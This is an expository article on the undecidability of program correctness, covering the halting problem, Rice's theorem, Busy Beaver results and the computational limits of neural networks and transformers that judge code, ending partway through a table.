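# What a neural network can represent about program correctness, given undecidability

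## What is undecidable about program correctness?

A program is correct if it meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. "Sorts the list" is too vague to be a specification, but "for every finite list of integers, returns the same integers in ascending order" is precise enough. Work from the 1930s implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. Neural networks still judge code, often well. How accurate they could be in principle depends on exactly what these results rule out, which is less than many programmers suppose.

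Most specifications concern semantic properties. A property is semantic when it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it, even if their code differs. Containing a while loop, by contrast, is a syntactic property, which can be checked by searching the program's text.

### Four semantic properties

The examples here are in Python, with integers of unlimited size. Safety means that the program never reaches a bad state. In the first program the bad state is a failed assertion, an error that stops the run when the stated condition is false:

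```
i = 0
while i < 10: i = i + 1
assert i == 10
```

This program is safe, since the loop always leaves `i` at 10.

Termination means that the program eventually stops:

```
n = int(input())
while n != 0:
    n = n - 1
```

The program stops after three passes through the loop if the input is 3, but runs forever if the input is −1. Whether a program stops on every input is a much harder question than whether it stops on one given input.

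Functional correctness means that the program returns the right output for each input:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

The specification might be "returns the larger of two integers, for every pair of integers". If we change `>` to `<` in the program, it still halts without an error, but it returns the wrong integer for every unequal pair.

Equivalence relates two programs, which must behave alike on all inputs:

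```
def total(n):
    s = sum(range(n + 1))
    return s
```

This program adds the numbers from 0 to `n`. The formula `n*(n+1)//2` gives the same result for every `n` from −1 upwards, but at −2 the program returns 0 and the formula gives 1. The two are therefore not equivalent over all integers, although tests on positive numbers alone would never reveal the difference.

### The halting problem

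The simplest undecidable question about a program is whether it ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing's 1936 paper dealt with close relatives of this question, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, and the logician Martin Davis was using the name "halting problem" by 1952. For some time, the proof that the problem is undecidable seems to have spread partly by word of mouth. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*, recalled that Turing had once told him a proof in a railway carriage, but that he had never seen one in print.

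The proof is short. Suppose that someone has written `halts(p, x)`, which takes the text `p` of a program and an input `x`, always stops, and returns True exactly when `p` stops on `x`. Anyone can then write this:

```
def d(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass
```

1. The program `d` takes a program text, calls `halts` to find out what that program does with its own text as input, and then does the opposite.
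2. Since `d` is a program, it too has a text. Call the text D, and run `d` on D.
3. The call `halts(D, D)` stops, by assumption, and returns True or False.
4. If it returns True, `d` enters the endless loop. So `d` does not stop on D, and True was the wrong answer.
5. If it returns False, `d` skips the loop and stops. So False was the wrong answer.

Either way `halts` is wrong about the pair (D, D), which contradicts the assumption. No such program exists.

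A program can take its own text as input, just as a compiler can compile its own source code. The proof applies to any program `halts`, whatever its length or sophistication, as long as `d` can call it and it always returns. The proof also constructs a counterexample, a program three lines longer than `halts` itself. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) had a computer check the argument step by step, for programs in a version of the language Lisp rather than for Turing machines, the idealised computers with unlimited memory that textbooks use.

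### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended undecidability from halting to every non-trivial semantic property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The proof is a reduction that turns any algorithm for deciding such a property into one for deciding halting.

Let P be the property, and let `loop` be a program that never returns on any input. Suppose for the moment that `loop` lacks P. Because P is non-trivial, some program `B` has it. Now take any program `M` and any input `x`, and write down a third program:

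```
def t(y):
    M(x)
    return B(y)
```

On input `y`, the program `t` first runs `M` on `x`, discards the result, and then runs `B` on `y`. If `M` stops on `x`, then `t` computes the same function as `B`, so it has P because P is semantic. If `M` does not stop on `x`, then `t` never reaches its last line, so it behaves like `loop` and lacks P. Therefore `t` has P exactly when `M` stops on `x`, and an algorithm that decided P could decide whether `M` stops on `x` by inspecting the text of `t`. Writing that text is mechanical and doesn't require running `t`, so it takes no longer when `M` runs forever. If `loop` has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P, with the final answer reversed.

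Even for a property as simple as "returns the square of its input", no algorithm can identify all and only the programs that have it, because a program can run any computation before it multiplies.

Strictly, Rice's theorem covers the function a program computes from inputs to outputs, while a failed assertion or a deleted file is an event during execution. The same construction also works for events. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies gatekeepers that must decide from the code alone whether an AI's program may run. In the paper, the program simulates `M` on `x` with no outward effect and performs a forbidden operation if the simulation stops, so it is safe exactly when `M` never stops on `x`.

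### Grades of difficulty

Some undecidable problems are semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. Halting on a given input is semi-decidable because an algorithm can run the program and answer yes if it stops. Not halting is not semi-decidable. If an algorithm could confirm every case of not halting, one could alternate its steps with those of the algorithm for halting until one of them answered, which would decide the halting problem.

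For safety, unlike halting, the negative answer is the one that can always be confirmed. An unsafe program has a finite counterexample, consisting of an input and a number of steps after which the bad state appears, and anyone can replay it. No general method can finitely confirm that safe programs are safe, since by the construction above it would also confirm every case of not halting. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any test that is practical to run, and a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture.

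Whether a program stops on every input is even harder to settle, because finite evidence cannot confirm either answer in general. Pérez-Acle shows this with two programs built from `M` and `x`. The first takes a number `n` and simulates `M` on `x` for `n` steps. It loops forever if `M` has stopped by then, and otherwise returns 0, so it stops on every input exactly when `M` never stops on `x`. The second ignores `n`, runs `M` on `x`, and then returns 0, so it fails to stop on some input (in fact, all of them) exactly when `M` never stops on `x`. A method that could confirm either termination on every input or failure to stop on some input would therefore also confirm that `M` never stops on `x`.

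The same two programs show that no general method can confirm that two programs are equivalent, or that they differ. The program that counts steps is equivalent to one that always returns 0 exactly when `M` never stops, and the program that ignores `n` differs from one that always returns 0 exactly when `M` never stops. Difference can't be confirmed in general only because some programs may never stop. If two programs always stop, a single input on which their outputs differ is a finite proof that they are not equivalent.

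A famous case of termination on every input needs only three lines:

```
def collatz(n):
    while n > 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

According to the Collatz conjecture, this loop ends for every starting number. ProofAtlas, a website for formal mathematics, has a computer-checked proof that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, but the full conjecture is still open. Pérez-Acle suggests that Collatz could replace Goldbach in the safety example, but this works for only part of the conjecture. If a starting number led to a second cycle, a finite run would be enough to show that it was a counterexample, but no finite run could show that a sequence climbed forever.

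Logicians have a notation for these grades. They write a property as a statement about numbers, with phrases of the form "there is a number" or "for every number" standing in front of a condition that a program can check in finite time. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete*, sets out the definitions:

- Σ₁ (sigma-one) has the form "there is": there is a number of steps after which `M` has stopped. These are exactly the semi-decidable properties.
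- Π₁ (pi-one) has the form "for every": after every number of steps, the program has reached no bad state. Here it is the noes that some algorithm confirms.
- Π₂ (pi-two) has the form "for every, there is": for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped.

The subscript counts the alternations between the two phrases, and the decidable properties are those in both Σ₁ and Π₁. Halting is complete for Σ₁, meaning that an algorithm can translate any other Σ₁ problem into a halting question, and halting on all inputs is complete for Π₂. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) states the known result that the hierarchy is strict, meaning that its levels are distinct. Termination on all inputs would therefore remain undecidable even with a device that answered every halting question correctly.

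| Property | General finite evidence for yes? | General finite evidence for no? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on one given input | Yes, a finished run | No | Σ₁ |
| Never reaches a bad state | No | Yes, a run that reaches one | Π₁ |
| Never returns a wrong output | No | Yes, an input with a wrong output | Π₁ |
| Stops on every input | No | No | Π₂ |
| Stops on every input with the right output | No | No | Π₂ |
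| Is equivalent to another program | No | No | Π₂ |

Functional correctness appears twice because the term sometimes includes termination and sometimes doesn't. (Both rows apply when a program can check whether an output is right for a given input, as is true of most specifications in practice.) "Safety" is ambiguous in the same way. Kim's "safety verification" requires termination, which puts it in Π₂, while Pérez-Acle's version doesn't and is in Π₁. Finding a correct program is harder than checking one. Kim's main theorem places the question of whether any program meets a given specification one level higher, in Σ₃.

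### What the theorems leave open

Every result so far concerns a single algorithm that has to handle infinitely many programs. The correctness of any one program is trivially decidable, because either an algorithm that always outputs "correct" or one that always outputs "incorrect" is right about it. Nobody knows which is right about the Goldbach program, but that can change. A program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis was in the same position until 2026, when Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis. That program is now known to be safe, but the proof did not change the theorems of computability.

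Restricting the language can also make termination decidable. If every loop in a language runs a fixed number of times, all its programs stop. Looser restrictions can also be enough. *Proving programs terminate using well orderings, Ramsey Theory, and Matrices* (2011) cites Tiwari's result that termination is decidable for a class of loops with linear conditions and updates. In another of the paper's examples, a user keeps supplying numbers during the run, and the program has to stop for every infinite sequence the user might enter. Deciding termination is then harder than every class in the hierarchy above.

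Whether a program halts is decidable in principle on a machine with finite memory. A machine with m bits has at most 2ᵐ states, so a run of more than 2ᵐ steps has repeated a state and will never stop. For any ordinary computer, however, 2ᵐ is far too large for this check to be practical.

Syntactic properties remain decidable, and some of them guarantee semantic ones. A type checker, for example, inspects a program's text, and in a suitably designed language a program that passes cannot produce certain errors when it runs. Programmers can also write code that a checker can verify. The Linux kernel loads small extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe, so programmers write extensions in a form the verifier can handle. More generally, a programmer can supply a proof with the code, and checking a finished proof is a routine computation.

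How often undecidability is an obstacle for ordinary programs is an empirical question. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a toy machine, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and found that running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. This is limited evidence about ordinary programs, because the count leaves out programs whose safety no available method could determine, which is where hard cases would be, and because random instruction sequences do not much resemble software. The result does agree with practical experience, since automatic tools that may answer "unknown" have proved termination for real Windows device drivers.

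### Sound and complete

Rice's theorem implies that any analysis that always halts with a yes or no answer about a non-trivial semantic property must be wrong about some program. An analysis is sound if it never accepts an incorrect program, which means it has no missed defects. It is complete if it accepts every correct program, which means it raises no false alarms. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an analysis that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

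Useful analyses give up a little soundness or completeness to keep the other. For example, a check that accepts a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it is sound but incomplete, since it rejects safe programs where the operation may sit in a line that never runs. Pérez-Acle measured this incompleteness on all the tiny machines of a certain kind. The check accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

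Research on static analysis, which examines programs without running them, mostly uses "soundness" and "completeness" in this sense. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (2022) uses them this way for abstract interpretation, a method that reasons about approximations of a program's values, and describes completeness as the rarer aim. Papers on bug finding often swap the two meanings. In *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023), soundness means that the bugs the tool reports are real, and completeness means that the tool eventually reports any given bug. The abstract of a 2016 talk at SPLASH, a programming conference, describes the same reversal between tools that run programs and tools that only read them.

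Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* gives a common definition: an analysis is sound when everything it claims is true. The confusion is over what it claims. A verifier's claim is "this program has no bugs", and a bug finder's is "this is a bug". If every program that a verifier accepts is free of bugs, then every program with a bug gets a warning, which is why Smaragdakis writes that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". Here the claim is always that a program is correct, so "sound" and "complete" have the meanings they have for a verifier.

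### Networks as algorithms

A neural network is a function that repeatedly multiplies lists of numbers by tables of numbers, adds, and applies a fixed non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training sets the table entries, which are called weights. The language models that judge code are mostly transformers, which turn text into lists of numbers and send these through a fixed number of layers. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. A model can also write text, called a chain of thought, and reread it before answering. Each word fragment it writes takes another forward pass, so the model gets more steps of computation than a single pass contains. A network can represent a property on a stated set of programs if some choice of weights makes its output match the property for every program in the set.

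The halting proof still applies to neural networks. On a computer, a network's weights are a finite list of finite-precision numbers, and ordinary software does the arithmetic, so the network and that software together form an algorithm. A forward pass always stops, and so does a chain of thought with a length limit. If this algorithm is used as `halts`, `d` is a counterexample. Further training changes the weights, and therefore the text of `d`, but the same argument applies. Pérez-Acle therefore lists learned classifiers among the gatekeepers that must err or abstain on some program.

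*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves that Rice's theorem also holds for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. No algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the functions that these networks compute. The networks in the proof store exact fractions of any size and can run indefinitely. They also include the full instruction set of a simple register machine alongside the matrix operations, so their equivalence to Turing machines depends little on the matrices. The theorem therefore does not show that a trained network of fixed size and precision is equally hard to analyze.

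When the judge is a neural network, the text of `d` contains the whole network, including its weights, and may be far longer than any input the network can take. The halting proof rules out a network that is right about all programs, but it leaves open whether some network could be right about every program short enough to fit in its input.

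## Can one network be right about every program up to a given length?

For any length limit, a network can in principle be right about every program within the limit, because only finitely many programs are that short and a large enough network can store all the answers. This holds for halting, safety, equivalence and any other property with a definite yes or no answer for each program. The result is weak, though, because the network may be too large to build and the argument provides no method for finding it.

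### Storing the answers

Suppose the property is halting and a program is a string of bits that runs without input. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits, including the empty one. Each either halts or doesn't (a string that is not a valid program counts as not halting), so a table with one entry per string can contain every correct answer, even if nobody can fill it in.

A network with a single hidden layer can store any such table. Adding a 1 and then zeros to each program, until it has n + 1 bits, gives all the programs the same length. The network has one hidden unit for each program that halts. The unit for the padded program 1011 computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2, where x₁ to x₄ are the input bits, and replaces a negative result with zero. It outputs 1 if the input is 1011 and 0 for any other four bits. Each of the other units likewise adds the bits that should be 1, subtracts the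 bits that should be 0, and then subtracts one less than the number of 1s in its padded program. The network's output is the sum of the units' outputs, which is 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest.

This network is enormous even for tiny programs. At 8 bits per character, it needs a table with about 1.6 × 10²⁹ entries to cover programs of up to 12 characters.

### Existing, building, training and knowing

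"A network can be right about every program of up to n bits" could mean that a correct network exists, which is true for every n. It could also mean that someone can build the network, that training can find it, or that someone can know it is correct, and none of these is true for every n.

If an algorithm could build a correct network for each n, anyone could decide whether a program halts by measuring its length, building the network for that length and running it on the program. Since halting is undecidable, no such algorithm exists. Any proposed method must fail at infinitely many lengths, because adding the correct networks by hand would fix a finite number of failures. Undecidability does not rule out a program that prints a correct network for a single length, such as n = 1000. Such a program exists, but there is no general method for telling which one it is.

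Training is an algorithm, so if another algorithm supplies the training examples, the two together are an algorithm for building networks, and they fail at infinitely many lengths too. Random starting weights don't help. If training succeeded more often than not at every length, an algorithm could go through all the possible random choices and take the majority answer, which would be right at every length. Labeling the examples is also hard, because running a program can show that it halts, but showing that it never halts takes a proof. People can add examples that no fixed algorithm produced, such as programs that mathematicians have recently proved never halt, but only for the programs somebody has managed to settle.

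Knowing that a network is correct requires a proof from some set of axioms. If, for every n, the axioms could prove some network correct, an algorithm could search through all proofs to find a correct network for any given n, which would again be a building method. So as long as the axioms prove only true statements about programs, there is a length beyond which they prove no network correct. Correct networks still exist beyond that length, and someone could have one without being able to prove it correct. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives the same argument for single programs: if every program that never halts could be proved never to halt, an algorithm could decide halting by listing these proofs and the halting programs side by side.

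### How many bits are enough?

The table has about 2ⁿ⁺¹ entries, but a much shorter piece of information settles all of them. Computer scientists call such information advice when it depends only on the length of the input. For halting, the advice can be the number K of programs of at most n bits that halt, which fits in n + 1 bits. Anyone who has K can proceed like this:

1. Run all the programs of at most n bits in parallel, one step each in turn.
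2. Count the ones that halt.
3. When the count reaches K, stop. Every program still running will run forever.

The difficulty is that the time until the last of these programs halts grows faster than any computable function f. For any such f, there is a program that contains the number n and runs for more than f(n) steps before it halts. Writing n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program stays the same, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. It is then one of the programs in step 1, so the wait is longer than f(n) steps.

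Gregory Chaitin defined a single number, Ω (omega), that contains the advice for every length. Ω is the probability that a program halts if its bits are chosen by coin tosses, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Each halting program of k bits contributes 2⁻ᵏ to Ω. Given the first n binary digits of Ω, one can run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that halt, until the total reaches the value of these digits. Any program of at most n bits that hasn't halted by then never will, because it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω.

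If a network is right about whether each program of up to n bits halts, its weights and the code that runs it can't total much less than n bits. Suppose they take D bits. A new program could contain them, use the network to find out which programs of at most n bits halt, run those to the end, and print the first string that none of them printed. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string, so the new program must be longer than n bits. It consists of the D bits and a short fixed part, so D is at least n minus a constant. The same argument shows that nobody can compress the first n digits of Ω much.

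Short advice exists for halting because some algorithm confirms every yes, and for safety because some algorithm confirms every no. Stopping on every input is in the class Π₂, and no algorithm confirms every yes or every no for it. No short advice exists for it either, as the following program shows. The program contains a number i and takes a number s as input. It adds up Ω as above and stops at the first moment after step s when the i-th digit of the running total is 1. That digit changes only finitely often, so the program stops for every s exactly when the i-th digit of Ω is 1. Writing i takes m bits if i is less than 2ᵐ, so a table of answers for programs only slightly longer than m bits contains about 2ᵐ digits of Ω, which are incompressible. A network that is right about stopping on every input therefore needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with program length, however long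 it takes to answer.

For halting, the bound of about n bits is easy to meet. A model with 10¹² 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weights, or 2 terabytes. The bound only rules out this model being right about all programs up to a length greater than about 2 terabytes. A million-line program takes up perhaps 40 megabytes, so the bound does not rule out the model being right about every program anyone has written by hand.

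### What a time limit costs

Running time is the tighter limit. A forward pass always stops after a predictable number of operations, so it can't carry out a procedure that waits for the K-th program to halt. If a network must answer within a given computable time limit, the size it needs to decide halting rises from about n bits to 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ bits, where c is a constant that depends on the limit.

The proof uses a family of 2ᵐ programs that are identical except for an m-bit number i. Each of them does the following:

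1. It goes through every network with fewer than 2ᵐ bits of weights and runs each one on all 2ᵐ programs in the family. This takes very long, but it finishes, because forward passes always stop.
2. Each network has now given a pattern of 2ᵐ answers, "halts" or "never halts". There are more possible patterns than networks, so some pattern came from no network. The program picks the first one.
3. It halts if the i-th answer in this pattern is "halts", and otherwise loops forever.

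(The programs need their own text for step 1, which they can get with the trick behind programs that print their own source code.) The family's actual behavior is therefore a pattern that no network in the list produced, so every network with fewer than 2ᵐ bits of weights is wrong about at least one of the programs.

For a model with 2 terabytes of weights, m = 44 is enough. Code that runs a transformer can fit in a few kilobytes, so the whole program might take ten kilobytes. Unlike the counterexample in the halting proof, it would fit easily into a language model's input. No model of that size can therefore be right about every program that fits in its input. This also holds for a model with a chain of thought, if the chain has a length limit. The minimum error rate rises quickly with m. With m = 60, the programs can follow a pattern on which every 2-terabyte network is wrong at least 49%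 of the time.

Nobody will come across these programs in practice. Before one of them could halt, it would have to run so many networks that the count has more than five trillion digits. The argument rules out perfection on all short programs, but it doesn't limit a network's accuracy on the programs people write.

### Five states, settled completely

One research project has completed a table of this kind. Its programs are Turing machines that work on an endless tape of zeros and ones. An n-state machine has at most one rule for each combination of its current state and the symbol it reads. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and the machine halts if there is no rule. The Busy Beaver number BB(n), also written S(n), is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before halting when started on a tape of zeros. Anyone who knows BB(n) can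 decide halting for all n-state machines started this way, because a machine still running after BB(n) steps will never stop.

Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that no halting five-state machine runs for longer.

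There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, so a description of one takes 44 bits. Most of them differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never reach. To avoid duplicates, the proof starts from a machine with no rules and adds a rule only when a run needs one, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. It passes each machine through a series of partial deciders, which are programs that always stop and answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes more deciders that the final proof did not need, each specialised in one kind of endless behaviour.

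| Method | How it settles a machine | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | Runs it until it halts or repeats itself, perhaps further along the tape | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| n-gram sets | Lists the short blocks of symbols that can occur on the tape | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated words | Describes the tape as repetitions of a few blocks | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata | Checks a ready-made description of the possible tapes | 23 | 0 |
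| Weighted automata | Does the same with descriptions that can also count | 17 | 0 |
| Long simulation | Runs it for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Reduction | Shows that it soon behaves like a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Individual proofs | One argument for each machine | 13 | 0 |

Loop detection settles 96.7% of the machines. The n-gram, repeated-word and automata methods all rely on an invariant, which is a set of situations that the machine starts in, never leaves and never halts in. The two automata methods use 40 invariants that people found beforehand. The proof only checks these, which is far easier than finding them.

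One of the 13 machines with individual proofs behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop, so even a very long run can be misleading. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

Earlier work on the problem was hard to trust. In the 1983 proof that BB(4) = 107, Allen Brady judged the last few machines by reading printouts of their runs. A 2003 program left only 43 five-state machines open by its author's count, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. In the new proof, Coq enumerates the machines, runs the deciders, and checks that the deciders are correct. A sceptical reader has to trust Coq and read one 121-line file, which contains the theorem and its definitions.

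A correct network for five-state machines is feasible. The collaboration has published the verdict for each of the 181,385,789 machines, so someone could build a network from this list or train one on it, and a computer could check its answers against every entry. But a network is hardly necessary, because a simulator that stops after 47,176,870 steps is right about all 16.7 trillion machines. The advice it needs is that number of steps, which takes 26 bits.

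### Six states

A six-state machine takes 56 bits to describe, only 12 more, but the simulator is already useless. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine, found in June 2025, that halts after about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps, where 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that even the much smaller record from 2022 has more digits than the universe has atoms. The number of six-state machines that halt would fit in 56 bits and be perfect advice, but using it would mean waiting at least as long as this machine runs. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson lists the related open problem of how many bits of advice are needed to get from BB(n) to BB(n + 1).

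Some six-state machines also encode hard mathematical problems. The best known is Antihydra, which the collaboration singled out in June 2024. It starts with 8 and repeatedly applies a rule similar to Collatz, replacing x by 3x/2 if x is even and by (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra halts if the count of odd numbers so far ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. Blanchard and colleagues report that if odd and even numbers occur like fair coin flips, the chance of this ever happening is below 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts.

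A network that answers "never halts" for Antihydra is almost certainly right, but nobody can confirm it. For another six-state machine, the same kind of estimate gives a 3/5 chance of running forever and a 2/5 chance of halting, so even the better guess has a 2/5 chance of being wrong. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a poor probabilistic model can assign probability 1 to halting for a machine that never halts.

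Of roughly 33 billion six-state machines in the reduced list, 1,303 were still open on 30 October 2026, or 608 if machines known to be equivalent count once. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, reports a clear rise in the number of machines solved in September 2026 and credits much of it to AI solvers. Antihydra and similar machines remain open, and Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

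### Machines that set theory cannot settle

With more states, machines can encode famous problems directly. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Any 25-state machine can be described in at most 333 bits, so a network that was right about every machine up to that length would have to be right about whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Similarly, a 744-state machine halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

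Some machines never halt, but the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. These axioms are called ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory), or ZFC with the axiom of choice added, which does not change which machines they can prove never halt. A machine can search through all possible proofs in ZF and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. It runs forever exactly when ZF is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this machine never halts. If the machine has k states, then ZF cannot determine BB(k) or any later value. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson concludes more generally that any fixed axioms can prove only finitely many Busy Beaver values.

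People have found ways to make such machines much smaller, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first one in 2016, with 7,910 states. Stefan O'Rear reduced this to 748 in the same year, though the first careful write-up, according to Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, came only in 2023, from a student, Johannes Riebel. By August 2025 the record was 432. In October 2026 it fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov built the 215-state machine. The last three machines have proofs that people formalised in Rocq with the help of AI models.

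A table for all 215-state machines covers programs of about 4,200 bits, or roughly half a kilobyte. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove any network correct on all of them. The smallest number of states at which ZF fails may be much lower, since ZF is known to settle only the machines with up to five states, and Aaronson conjectures that it already fails at 20. Weaker theories fail at fewer states. In November 2026, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed news of a 192-state machine, found with ChatGPT, that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent.

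Mathematicians can adopt stronger axioms that imply the consistency of ZF, and then prove that Reshetnikov's machine never halts. But there is another machine whose halting those axioms cannot decide. A network that answers "never halts" for the 215-state machine is right if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, although ZF cannot prove that answer.

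## What can a transformer compute about a program, with and without written-out reasoning?

A network that stores every answer is far too large to build, so a transformer has to work answers out. Its weights and number of layers stay the same whatever the length of its input, so in one forward pass it can carry out only computations that finish in a fixed number of parallel stages. With a chain of thought, it can also carry out step-by-step computations, but the length of the chain limits the number of steps.

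### One forward pass is a shallow circuit

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists in two stages. The first stage, attention, computes a score for each pair of tokens, turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives the token a weighted average of numbers from the other tokens. In code, attention can copy information from the line that assigned `x` to a later use of `x` by giving that line nearly all the weight. In the second stage, a small network processes each token's list separately.

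Complexity theorists compare this with circuits made of gates, each of which computes one bit from other bits. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of constant depth can solve it with a number of gates polynomial in the input length n. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All but NOT can take any number of inputs.

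Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey, explain why one forward pass stays inside TC⁰:

1. A score is the product of two short lists of numbers with about log n bits each. A circuit of constant depth can compute it.
2. An average adds up to n such numbers. Constant depth is enough for this too, but only with majority gates.
3. The small network multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, again in constant depth.
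4. The number of layers is fixed, so the total depth is constant. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

Telling n positions apart takes log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens. If precision stays fixed while the input grows, an attention weight of 1/n eventually rounds to zero, and the transformer can no longer average over the whole input. Its forward pass then falls into AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute majority, so they can't tell whether a string of brackets has more opening than closing ones.

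TC⁰ is not a weak class. Its circuits can count, sort, and multiply long integers. What they seem to lack is the ability to follow a long sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before:

```
b = x and y
c = not b
d = c or z
```

If a program continues like this for thousands of lines, a pass through a hundred layers has no obvious way to compute the last value, though nobody has proved that it can't. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

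These results are about a single transformer that handles inputs of every length. Up to any fixed length, a large enough network can store the answers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which each input length N has its own circuit, and that circuit can store whether the N-th Turing machine halts. The theorems exclude such cases by requiring that a simple algorithm can construct the circuit or transformer for each length.

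### Blank tokens and repeated layers

The argument above gives only an upper limit. An ordinary transformer may not reach all of TC⁰, because each layer compares about n² pairs of tokens, while a TC⁰ circuit can have n³ gates or more. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) closed this gap in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* by adding blank tokens after the input.

The blank tokens provide working space. Suppose a transformer has to determine whether a program has three lines such that the first assigns a variable, the second overwrites it and the third reads it. With n³ blank tokens, the transformer can use one for each triple of positions and check all the triples at once. In general, nᵏ blank tokens are enough to evaluate a logical formula about k positions, built from "for some position", "for every position" and "for most pairs of positions". Such formulas define exactly the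 problems in TC⁰, so a transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve those problems and no others.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes averaging hard attention, in which a token divides all its weight equally among the tokens with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token at least a little weight. Svete and colleagues proved that padded transformers can compute the same things with either kind of attention, provided that the model's parameters may depend on the input length in a simple way. What these transformers can compute depends on their precision and depth, but not on the length of each token's list of numbers, as long as the list is long enough to tell the positions apart.

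A transformer can gain depth without gaining weights by running the same block of layers repeatedly. One use is control-flow reachability, the question of whether some sequence of jumps leads from the first line of a program to a given line, regardless of whether the conditions on the way can be true. In the first round, the transformer marks every pair of lines where the second can run directly after the first. In each later round, it marks a pair (u, w) if (u, v) and (v, w) are already marked for some line v. The maximum path length covered starts at one step and doubles with each later round, so 11 rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 steps and 21 rounds cover about a million.

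Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomial padding and about logᵈ n repetitions solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, which allows circuits of depth about logᵈ n. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very fast. If NC is smaller than P, as most complexity theorists believe, some polynomial-time problems need more consecutive steps than this method can provide.

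### What a chain of thought adds

In a chain of thought, each new forward pass can use everything the model has written so far. To run the three lines above, a model can write down the value of `b`, then `c`, then `d`, looking up the earlier values it needs at each step. The chain is then about as long as the program.

The general proof makes a transformer simulate a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the current position on the tape, finds the latest earlier step when the machine was at that position, and looks up what the machine wrote there. This resembles finding a variable's current value from its latest assignment.

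| Extra computation | What a transformer can solve | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax or averaging hard |
| Polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC⁰ | Softmax or averaging hard |
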